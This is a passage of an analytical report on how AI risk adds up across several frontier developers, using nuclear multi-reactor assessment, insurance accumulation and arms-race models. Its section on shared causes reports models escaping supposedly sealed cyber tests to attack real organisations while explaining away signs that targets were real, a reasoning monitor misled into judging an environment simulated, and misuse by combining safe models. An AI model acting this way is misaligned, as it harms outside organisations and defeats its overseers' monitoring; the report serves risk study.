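The inputs are the single-reactor assessments, records of past failures and information about local hazards. Much of the new work is in step 3. The Seabrook analysts classed earthquakes, tornadoes and power cuts as events that affect both reactors, and internal fires and burst pipes as events that affect only one. They put loss of cooling water in an intermediate category because it affects both only under certain conditions. The output is a set of frequencies and a curve showing how often the site would exceed each level of harm. At Seabrook, accidents at one reactor accounted for most of the frequent, milder outcomes, and accidents at both accounted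 for most of the rare, severe ones.

American operating records confirm that links between reactors are common. Plants filed 4,207 reports of abnormal events or conditions from 2000 to 2011, and 391 of these (9%) involved more than one reactor on a site. Shared components accounted for 34% of the 391, and organisational causes for 41%. Few of these reports concerned anything close to an accident, but they suggest that shared management links reactors at least as often as shared hardware does.

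The beta-factor model also needed refinement, because assuming that every common cause affects the whole station would have greatly exaggerated the chance of accidents at both reactors. The Seabrook analysts had eight relevant records of backup diesel generators failing from a common cause. They judged that one of these causes would have disabled all four generators at the station, and the other seven only the two at a single reactor.

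Suppose that each of five AI developers still faces a 0.3% annual risk from shared causes, but that each such cause affects only two of them. To keep each developer's risk the same, these causes must occur more often, in 0.75% of years. The annual chance of at least one failure becomes 4.18%, and the chance of two or more rises to 0.80%, compared with 0.35% when a shared cause affects all five. But a failure of all five in one year again becomes practically impossible. An assessor therefore needs to know how many developers a shared cause would affect, as well as how much of their risk it accounts for.

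The harm can depend heavily on how many incidents occur. Some nuclear plants in Ontario, Canada, have four reactors that share a containment system, which is meant to keep radioactive material from escaping. Ontario Power Generation, which runs some of these plants, found that a large release would require accidents at three or four reactors. It is unknown how many AI incidents would overwhelm society's defences, but there is no reason to expect harm to grow in proportion to their number.

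Several difficulties remain even in the nuclear case. Radiation sickness sets in only above a certain dose, so two releases together can do much more harm than the same two would separately. Analysts struggle to predict how well operators would work at one reactor while a nearby one was releasing radiation. Data on equipment failures that cross from one reactor to another are scarce, and a report published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still recommends further research on how to model them. The IAEA's later guidance, *Multi-unit Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2023), gives a detailed method for estimating core damage, but only principles for estimating releases and a "path forward" for estimating their consequences. The NRC has documented its own assessment of integrated site risk as part of a project covering several reactors and other sources of radiation.

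An assessor of AI developers could borrow step 3's sorting of causes and the practice of reporting single and multiple failures separately. Step 2 would be the obstacle, because frontier developers have no equivalent of the single-reactor assessment. Nuclear methods also depend on analysts being able to list most of the ways a system can fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this fits AI poorly, since language models work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Experience at the Oconee plant in South Carolina suggests that such an assessment can be useful anyway, because the main benefit there came from finding a weak point, which didn't require an exact estimate. In 1976, a flood nearly disabled the safety pumps of all three of the plant's reactors, and the plant made changes. A 1983 assessment showed that those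 changes weren't enough, and further work reduced the estimated frequency of core damage from flooding at least tenfold.

### Dividing a risk limit among developers

A regulator can also use the formula in reverse, starting with the total risk that society will accept and working out how much each developer may pose. If the limit for the industry is L and n independent developers share it equally, each may have a risk of:

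q = 1 − (1 − L)^(1/n)

For a total risk of 1% a year and five developers, q is 0.201%. Dividing 1% by five gives nearly the same limit, 0.200%, and keeps the total within 1% however the risks depend on each other, because the chance of at least one failure can never exceed the sum of the separate risks. A regulator can therefore set this limit without knowing β.

If the regulator did know that β was 30%, it could allow each developer a risk of 0.264% and still keep the chance of at least one failure at 1%. This would be unwise, because the chance of two or more failures would be 0.083%, about twenty times as high as with independent developers at 0.201% each. A regulator that cares about simultaneous failures would need a separate limit for them, and would also have to address the shared cause, because individual developers can do little about it.

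A limit on each developer's risk doesn't control the total, which grows with the number of developers. If each may pose a risk of 0.2%, five developers could pose about 1% together, and ten could pose nearly 2%. To keep the total at 1% when the number doubled, the regulator would have to lower each developer's limit to 0.1% or reserve part of the 1% for new entrants. Risk also accumulates over time. A risk of 1% a year that stays constant and independent from year to year becomes 9.6% over ten years, so a limit of 1% for the decade would allow five developers only about 0.02% each per year.

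Equal shares are the simplest choice, but unequal shares can add up to the same 1% total. For example, one developer could have 0.6% and the other four 0.1% each. Whether that split is fair depends on how one divides responsibility among developers, which is a separate question from how their risks add up.

### When the first success decides the outcome

The formula for independent risks can also give a badly wrong answer if one developer's success changes what the others can do. A commenter on an online forum gave a deliberately simple example. Several developers are trying to build an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. Each has an 80% chance of succeeding and, if it succeeds, a 10% chance that its system is safe. The first to succeed decides the outcome, because a safe system would prevent the others from building dangerous ones.

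The chance of doom is then the chance that at least one developer succeeds, multiplied by the 90% chance that the first system is unsafe. With one developer, it is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. With two, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96%, so the chance of doom is 86.4%. With three, these chances are 99.2% and 89.28%. The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points, although it would pose a 72% risk by itself.

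| Developers | Adding the separate risks | Formula for independent risks | First success decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| 2 | 144% | 92.16% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 216% | 97.80% | 89.28% |

Adding the developers' risks here gives a total above 100%, which is impossible. The formula for independent risks stays below 100% but still overstates the danger, because it counts the risk from a second or third developer even after a safe system has ended the race. As the number of developers grows, the formula approaches 100%, while the true figure in the example can't exceed 90%.

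Whether small risks can be added together depends on how likely the developers are to succeed. If each of five had only a 1% chance of building such a system, and a 90% chance of making it unsafe, the total risk would be 4.41%. Adding the separate risks would give 4.5%, and the formula for independent risks would give 4.42%. If instead all five were certain to succeed and each had a 1% chance of making an unsafe system, each developer's separate risk would still be about 1%, but the total would also be just 1%, because only the winner's system would matter. Adding would give 5%, and the formula would give 4.90%.

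If some developers are more careful than others, the total risk depends on how likely each is to finish first. If a careless developer is certain to succeed and has a 10% chance of producing an unsafe system, the total risk is 10%. If a careful developer with a 1% chance then entered the race and had a 30% chance of finishing first, the total would fall to 7.3%. An additional developer can therefore lower the risk, at least if it doesn't make the others hurry.

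All of this depends on the first safe system stopping every later dangerous one. If it didn't, each developer would be a separate source of danger, and 97.80% would be the right figure for three developers. The example fits only a narrow kind of loss of control and has little to do with accidents or misuse, where one company's safe product doesn't prevent another's from causing harm.

### Where the probabilities come from

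Every calculation so far has taken the developers' risks as given. In practice, an assessor has to estimate them from experiments, historical records and expert judgement, all of which have serious flaws. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, say that benchmarks can show whether an AI model has an ability, but not how likely that ability is to be used or how harmful its use would be. Incident records often omit what AI contributed to an attack. Few experts understand both AI and a field such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and experts struggle to give informed estimates without data to start from.

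Scenario models try to combine the strengths of all three. They break a harmful event into stages and estimate each separately, which is usually easier than guessing the overall probability. The cyber models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) are among the most developed examples. The researchers first chose representative attacks. For each, they estimated the risk with little or no use of AI, drawing on threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. They recorded the results in a Bayesian network, a diagram of factors in which the probability of each depends on the factors that lead to it.

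The researchers next estimated how much AI changes each factor. AI can increase the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that a given step succeeds, or the damage from a successful attack. The researchers linked these factors to models' scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks. For one scenario, they ran a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. For the other scenarios, they experimented with using language models as the experts. Finally, they repeatedly drew random values from the estimated range for each factor to produce a range for the total damage.

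The approach makes every assumption visible, so critics can dispute a particular step. But only one specialist reviewed each estimate of the risk without AI. The simulated experts are also hard to trust. Jackson and colleagues report that these experts' estimates can be coherent and plausible, but nobody has shown that the estimates are accurate in absolute terms, and using AI models to judge the danger of AI models is somewhat circular.

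Such a model would need changes before it could cover five developers. Much of what it describes, such as the number of criminals and the quality of companies' defences, is the same for every developer, so running it separately for each one and adding the results could count the same criminals five times. A single scenario in which attackers choose among all the available AI models would be better. It would also capture attackers' tendency to look for the weakest safeguards, which a sum of separate estimates would miss.

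Assuming independence can greatly understate the risk in a scenario where harm requires every step to succeed, whereas it tends to overstate the chance that at least one of several developers fails. Most current risk models treat the factors within a scenario as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. An attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds about 3% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if one underlying ability determines all five.

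Modelling the links between factors properly takes a lot of information, because any two factors might be related. Five factors have 10 pairs, and ten have 45. Jackson and colleagues see this as a practical argument for simple models, since estimates of the links may be so uncertain that they make the result worse. Five developers also have 10 pairs, which is one reason to start with a single β and vary it to see how much the answer changes.

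Assessors can revise their estimates as evidence arrives. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which start from an expert's belief and adjust it in proportion to the strength of new data. When disasters are rare, the estimate changes slowly. Suppose experts put each developer's yearly risk at 1% and are about as confident as if they had seen one disaster in 100 years of a developer's operation. Three years without a disaster at five developers would add 15 developer-years of evidence and lower the estimate only to about 0.87%. Without that starting belief, those 15 developer-years would rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 18% a year.

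The clean record would also be weak evidence about the next generation of AI models. Flood modellers can compare their predictions with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Analysts can still check whether a risk model's results depend heavily on a doubtful input, though a model that passes this check could still be wrong.

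### Ranges and rankings

A single number is easiest to defend for frequent harms that companies can count, such as accidents in ordinary use. For rare catastrophes, the uncertainty about each developer's risk usually outweighs the uncertainty about how the risks are related. If experts agree only that each developer's yearly risk lies between 0.1% and 3%, the formula for independent developers gives a total between 0.5% and 14.1%. Allowing for any kind of dependence widens that range only slightly, to 0.1–15%. Publishing 4.90% would suggest more precision than anyone has. Errors are also unlikely to cancel, because experts who misjudge one company's risk have probably misjudged the others' in the same way.

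The relevant end of the range depends on the decision. A regulator checking whether the industry is within a 1% limit should look at the upper end, and Jackson and colleagues say that enforcing thresholds may require conservative assumptions. Even the upper end may be too low, because scenario models cover only some of the ways harm could happen. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested that many current methods in effect give a lower bound. A lower bound above the limit would still show that the industry had exceeded it.

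Often, though, the decision is which precaution to take first, and a ranking may be enough for that. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the same measure as the most helpful. They recommend running several models with different assumptions and comparing the results, as climate scientists do.

In the example with a 30% shared cause, the better risk to reduce depends on whether the aim is to prevent any failure or to prevent multiple failures. Halving every developer's own risks would reduce the chance of at least one failure from 3.74% to 2.03%, while halving the shared cause would reduce it only to 3.60%. For two or more failures, halving the developers' own risks would reduce the chance from 0.35% to 0.31%, while halving the shared cause would reduce it to 0.20%. The better choice on each measure stays the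 same if every risk is really ten times smaller. If every risk is ten times larger, two developers will often fail in the same year by coincidence, and reducing their own risks becomes the better choice on both measures.

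## Shared causes and interactions between developers' systems

The beta-factor model in the previous section uses β, the share of each developer's risk that comes from common causes. Its value for AI is unknown, but some common causes are known. Frontier developers rent from the same cloud companies, train models in similar ways, connect them to the same software and hire the same outside testers. In 2026, a fault at one of those testers let models from four developers break into real organisations' systems. Developers' systems can also act on one another directly, which β doesn't capture because it covers only failures with a common cause.

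### What the developers share

**Chips and clouds.** Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 60% of the cloud computing on which AI agents run, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. An outage, a configuration error or a successful attack at any one of them could disable a large share of the agents in use. Insurers have modelled cloud outages for years, so the evidence on this risk is relatively good. An outage hurts businesses that rely on agents, but it doesn't help anyone steal or misuse a model. A security flaw in a widely used chip or cloud could be worse, because it might expose several developers' models to the same thief. There is much less evidence about this danger, and differences in hardware reduce the danger somewhat. For example, Google designs its own AI chips, so a flaw in Nvidia's would not affect every developer equally.

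Everyone who builds on the developers' models in turn depends on the same few companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of deployments, so a change at one company can affect thousands of businesses at once, even when no attacker is involved. In 2025, for example, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions.

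If several developers train on the same poisoned web pages, their models may all learn the same hidden fault. Similar safety training may also make the models vulnerable to the same jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of attack, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* found none that had persisted or caused a major loss.

The evidence is firmer for ordinary mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Wrong answers on test questions are very different from dangerous behaviour, but the result is a reason not to assume that five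 companies' models make errors independently.

**Software and agent protocols.** Many agents connect to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, so a vulnerability in it could affect agents built on any developer's models. Widely used applications carry a similar risk. Security researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. Researchers found most known vulnerabilities of this kind before anyone exploited them at scale.

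Independent testing is supposed to reduce risk, but it can also leave competing developers relying on the same evaluator. METR, an independent organisation that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). In September, Anthropic announced an agreement that gives METR wide access to Anthropic's test transcripts and staff. A thief who broke into METR might therefore find confidential material from several developers.

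METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

An error in one evaluator's methods can also affect results for several developers. METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating by the model. If that approach were wrong, METR's results for other companies' models could be wrong in the same direction. The same would apply to the US government, which announced agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Fortune (2026) noted that the announcement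 later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Using more evaluators would reduce dependence on any one evaluator's methods. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* names four evaluators besides METR that Anthropic has approached, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

### The tests that reached real organisations

Irregular, a security company, builds simulated computer networks for testing how well AI models can hack. In a typical exercise, a model has to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In 2026, some of these environments were connected to the internet without the developers' knowledge, and a few models attacked real organisations.

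After OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in six of those runs. The search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic attributes all four to environments built by its partner Irregular. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

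The other developers also named Irregular in their statements. OpenAI (2026) said Irregular notified it on 29 July of a test in which a model had entered a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving its model internet access, in a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed its case only in September, after a newspaper reported it, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. An Irregular spokesperson quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) said Google's case was the same problem that had affected the other companies.

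Irregular wasn't involved in every such incident that summer. OpenAI's statement also covers a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and OpenAI says that this test and the incident involving Irregular were both separate from the Hugging Face breach.

| Developer | Timing | Who provided the test environment | What the models reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four incidents, the earliest in January 2026 | Irregular | Several outside organisations |
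| Google | May 2026 | Irregular | Three companies |
| OpenAI | Irregular reported it on 29 July | Irregular | One website |
| Meta | Meta confirmed it on 6 August | Irregular | One outside service |
| OpenAI and another developer | 25–28 July | AISI | Outside accounts and services, in 19 separate events |

AISI had connected its test to the internet so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would, but it hadn't told them explicitly how they could use that access. Two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from another developer, probably Anthropic, which has mentioned an incident that AISI reported while testing Claude Mythos 5.

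The cases at Irregular are the clearest example so far of one cause affecting several frontier developers. One contractor's error affected four of them, and Anthropic's first incident happened about six months before anybody noticed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that models from several of its customers attacked the same real domain. The domain's owner faced the combined effect of several developers' tests, while each developer's report covered only that developer's part.

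Accounts differ on how widespread the fault was. Irregular traces it to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different ones. Anthropic's account seems more likely to be right, since Irregular itself blames most of the issues on its controls over internet access, which could affect any scenario. No one can calculate β from these cases either. Irregular said that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations but didn't give the total number of incidents, and security experts criticised this omission in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

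Even such a low rate matters when several companies use the same environment. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a developer running 5,000 simulations would have a 39% chance of at least one incident. If four developers each ran 5,000, the chance that at least one of them had an incident would be 86%.

The internet connection was only part of the cause. In July Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had been told in their instructions that they were offline. By September it had concluded instead that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. In its simulation of parts of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Repairing Irregular's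 environments therefore removes the shared trigger but leaves a tendency in the models that another badly designed test could expose.

It's less clear whether the developers share that tendency. Google said Gemini stopped before doing further damage in each of its three cases. An internal Anthropic model also stopped once it worked out that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually continued. A single run can therefore make a model look safer than it is. The public evidence is too limited to rank the companies.

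### When the joint effect exceeds the separate ones

In all these cases, each model could have done its damage without any other model. By contrast, two systems interact when the harm they cause together differs from the sum of what each would cause alone. This is worrying when the combined harm is larger.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that two models together can complete some harmful tasks much more often than either could alone. A capable model that refused dangerous requests handled the difficult but innocent-looking parts of each task, and a weaker model with looser safeguards handled the easy but harmful parts. A person divided some of the tasks, and the weaker model divided others. When the task was to write code with security flaws, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in more than 40% of attempts, while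 neither exceeded about 3% alone.

If both models had a 3% success rate, the formula for independent risks would give 5.9% for the pair, and addition would give 6%. The pair's actual success rate was about seven times higher. Adding separate risk estimates gives an upper limit only if each estimate includes the effects of other developers' systems, and a company that tests its model in isolation leaves those effects out.

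Both models are long out of date, so their rates are weak evidence about current systems, but later work suggests the problem persists. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), Kaunismaa and colleagues trained open-weight models on a safeguarded frontier model's answers to harmless questions. On hazardous chemistry tasks, the training closed about 40% of the gap between the open-weight model and a frontier model without safeguards. The effect grew as the frontier model became more capable. One developer's progress can therefore make another developer's open model more dangerous, even if the first developer's filters block every harmful answer.

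Testing every combination would be a lot of work, since five developers with four models each would have 190 possible pairs, 160 of which combine models from different developers. An assessor could start with the pairs most useful to an attacker, which combine the most capable protected models with the most capable open-weight ones. A developer can run such tests on its own model, but it can't control which open-weight models appear after its model's release.

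In the AISI test, two companies' agents interacted in a small, unplanned way. One agent left a login credential publicly accessible, and the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, found and reused it while working on its own task. The agents weren't cooperating, and OpenAI reports no serious harm from the reuse, but it couldn't have happened if AISI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol alone.

Interactions will become more common as businesses let their agents deal with one another. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* uses a classification by Hammond and colleagues with three basic failures:

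- Miscoordination, where agents want compatible things but fail to fit their actions together.
- Conflict, where they pursue incompatible goals.
- Collusion, where they cooperate against the interests of users or society.

Feedback can make any of these worse. In a flash crash, for example, one trading program's sales lower the price, and the lower price causes other programs to sell, so the market can keep falling even if every program is working as designed.

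The evidence from AI agents is mostly small-scale. In one study, two agents received the same scam message and each correctly judged it fake. They then agreed with each other instead of checking independently, which left them overconfident about the security of the system they were overseeing. In early 2023, people prompted Microsoft's Bing chatbot to adopt an evil persona and posted the results online. The chatbot found those posts in later searches, which made the persona easier to bring out. More recently, agents on social networks built for them have kept up conversations for at least nine days without human oversight. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents used an internal message board to help one another before the Hugging Face breach, although those agents all came from one company.

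A more serious possibility is a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to the next. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that personal agents connected by email, chat and shared documents have "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". Researchers have demonstrated prompts that spread themselves from agent to agent, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* found no case that had caused a major loss. It estimates that no more than fifty people worldwide study failures among multiple agents full-time, so the lack of documented harm may partly reflect how few people are looking for it.

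### How insurers treat many claims from one event

Insurers can go bankrupt if they mistake connected losses for independent ones. Accumulation risk is their term for the possibility that one event will cause many claims.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that use AI agents, and each has a 1% chance a year of making a $10 million claim. On average the insurer pays ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the claims are independent, even a one-in-a-hundred-year loss is about 18 claims, or $180 million. But if 270 of the businesses depend on the same AI provider and all claim when it fails, a single failure would cost the insurer $2.7 billion. The average yearly cost could be the same in both cases, but the insurer would need far more capital to survive the second.

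*Underwriting the Agent Economy* sorts the sources of accumulation risk into three types. A single point of failure is one company or tool on which many customers rely, such as a cloud or model provider. A correlation risk is an outside trigger that affects otherwise separate systems, such as a jailbreak that works on every model. A systemic risk comes from interactions among agents. The distinction is useful beyond insurance because the remedies differ. A second supplier helps with a single point of failure, but not if both suppliers' models have the same flaw.

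Cyber insurance modellers map which policyholders depend on which suppliers, then work through catastrophe scenarios. A full scenario defines the event, traces how losses would spread, and estimates both the largest plausible loss and the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years. It also estimates how much insurers would pay and how much would fall on reinsurers, the companies that insure them. The paper recommends the same approach for AI, but much of the necessary information is missing. The paper found no one systematically tracking what share of deployed agents rely on the same model providers, clouds, tools or data sources.

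For now, insurers limit their exposure more bluntly, by excluding large-scale failures at AI providers from some policies and by capping coverage, typically at tens of millions of dollars. But as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it, so many insurers don't know how much they could lose from one event.

One accident can also financially harm companies that had nothing to do with it. The paper estimates that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown, especially if insurers suddenly withdrew cover. The figure comes from a worst-case scenario, and the paper's corresponding author works for a company that specialises in insuring AI, so it is better read as a warning than as a forecast. In an earlier paper, *When Does Regulation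 by Insurance Work?*, the same author (Trout, 2025) argued that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the reputation of the whole industry, including its careful members.

An insurer's total still differs from cumulative risk. A court ruling that makes developers liable for more kinds of damage would increase claims without making anybody less safe, while a gradual loss of public trust could be very harmful without producing any claims. Private insurers would also struggle to cover catastrophes costing more than the low tens of billions of dollars, so they may put the least effort into modeling the outcomes that matter most here.

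### How far variety and defence reduce the risk

The main counterargument is that frontier developers use different models, hardware and suppliers, and that a single company often offers several families of models that fail in different ways. This argument is strong for outages, as long as businesses' backup providers can handle the extra demand. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes standard ways of spreading that demand so that one provider's failure doesn't overload the next.

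Variety among models helps less with mistakes. If two models tend to give the same wrong answers, the second will miss many of the first's errors when checking its work. Variety can even increase the risk of misuse, because attackers have more models to choose from and more ways to combine them.

Rapid change also offers some protection, because developers replace models and software so often that a hidden flaw may not last long enough to affect many users. But a fault in Irregular's environments remained for months while developers replaced the models they tested there.

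One developer's systems can also help protect people against another's. Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a small group of trusted organisations because of its hacking ability. The group, called Project Glasswing, included Anthropic's competitors Google and Microsoft. If defenders can use such a model to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable one, the combined risk falls. An assessment that counted only Mythos's potential for harm would miss this reduction. How much the risk falls depends on how quickly defenders make the repairs and how soon a similar model becomes available to everyone.

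Disclosure between competitors has already helped. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic's search, which led to the discovery of Irregular's fault and to warnings for the other developers. The organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions themselves.

AI systems that monitor other AI systems have a mixed record. Anthropic found that its new tools for blocking dangerous actions as they happen would reliably have caught the behaviour in its incidents. But another set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor built on a competitor's model might avoid this error, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so that would need to be tested first.

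Some defences would have to work across companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests firewalls that stop malicious prompts from passing between organisations, and circuit breakers that slow or isolate large groups of agents that behave abnormally, much as stock exchanges halt trading. A developer acting alone could stop only its own agents, and it would bear the cost of building tools that benefited everyone.

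## How the number of competitors changes each developer's caution

A developer that takes precautions its rivals skip may fall behind them, so the risk it poses can change when a rival enters the market or speeds up. In the earlier example of five independent developers with a 1% yearly risk each, an equally careful sixth would raise the chance of at least one disaster from 4.90% to 5.85% if the others changed nothing. If the original five respond by shortening their testing, and this raises their risk to 1.2% each, the chance rises to 6.80%. The sixth developer's arrival then adds twice as much risk, and half of the increase comes from the other five.

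Nobody has measured how strongly AI developers adjust their caution in response to one another. Most of the theoretical work comes from game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

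A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The higher the maximum ability μ, the more ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 10, a team gains one point by skipping every precaution, while abilities can differ by up to ten.

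The model assumes the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The simplest case is one where teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's victory, so it gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and its AI would now be slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives:

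s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

With μ = 2 and e = 1, two competing teams each take full precautions. With five, each team chooses a safety level of only 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it loses less by making its own victory dangerous, but it gains as much as before from cutting precautions.

If every team's capability is public, safety depends on Δ, the leader's capability lead over the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must cut its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to challenge. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% risk of disaster. Extra teams tend to shrink the lead, which averages μ/(n + 1).

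The formulas give these risks of disaster when e = 1:

| What each team knows | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33.3% | 66.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's | 41.7% | 67.2% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but not when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners on safety. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

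More information also increases the danger throughout the table, though public information can be safer than private information when enmity is lower. Enmity has a large effect too. With five fully informed teams and μ = 2, halving enmity (e) reduces the risk from 67.2% to 45.2%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between teams, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the right μ or e for frontier AI. The important result is the direction of the effects, which depends on the assumptions.

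### Which assumptions change the conclusion

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck affect the outcome. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and a "decisiveness" parameter m determines how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50.

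More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a corner is more likely to change the result. Decisiveness also determines whether public information makes a race safer. States that learn they are level may abandon safety to get ahead, whereas a state that learns it is far behind may stop taking risks to catch up. When small leads decide the race, the danger from level states is the stronger effect, and public information is riskier than private information. When luck matters more, public information is safer. In the main numerical example, which assumes high enmity, the switch comes at an m of about 6.

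The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the benefit of openness. The United States believed it was far behind the Soviet Union and hurried to build missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik illustrates the danger of openness. The Soviet Union's public success in a close race pushed the Americans to speed up, and they launched their own satellite four months later. Because these cases were chosen to fit a model, they don't test it, but they do show that both effects are plausible.

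Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's safety matters too, both sides take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of the precautions it takes. Frontier AI seems closer to this version, since a developer in fifth place can still lose control of a model or have it stolen. But the analysis covers only two states, so it isn't direct evidence of what a sixth developer would do.

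Other models give different results for how rivals' hostility and the size of the disaster affect caution. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A very hostile laggard may use it while still behind, so a narrower gap can make the race safer. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players deploy early if moving first brings a large enough advantage, however large the shared catastrophe would be.

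Frontier developers know a good deal about one another from benchmarks, and the leaders are only about two months apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This combination would be dangerous if winning the race brought a lasting advantage. So far it doesn't seem to bring much of one, since the order at the top keeps changing and several companies sell competing models. That might change if an AI system could build better successors without human help, because a lead of a few weeks could then grow instead of closing.

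### One mistaken judgement is enough

Adding developers can increase the risk even if they don't compete. Suppose five developers each have a model that could help people make biological weapons, and publishing any one model's weights would be a serious mistake. All five want to do the right thing, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten developers it would be about 65%.

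When each member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everybody, and that member is often the one that has made a mistake. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The danger is greatest for actions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. The curse also applies to pauses, because one developer that wrongly thinks it is safe to continue can undo much of what the others gain by stopping.

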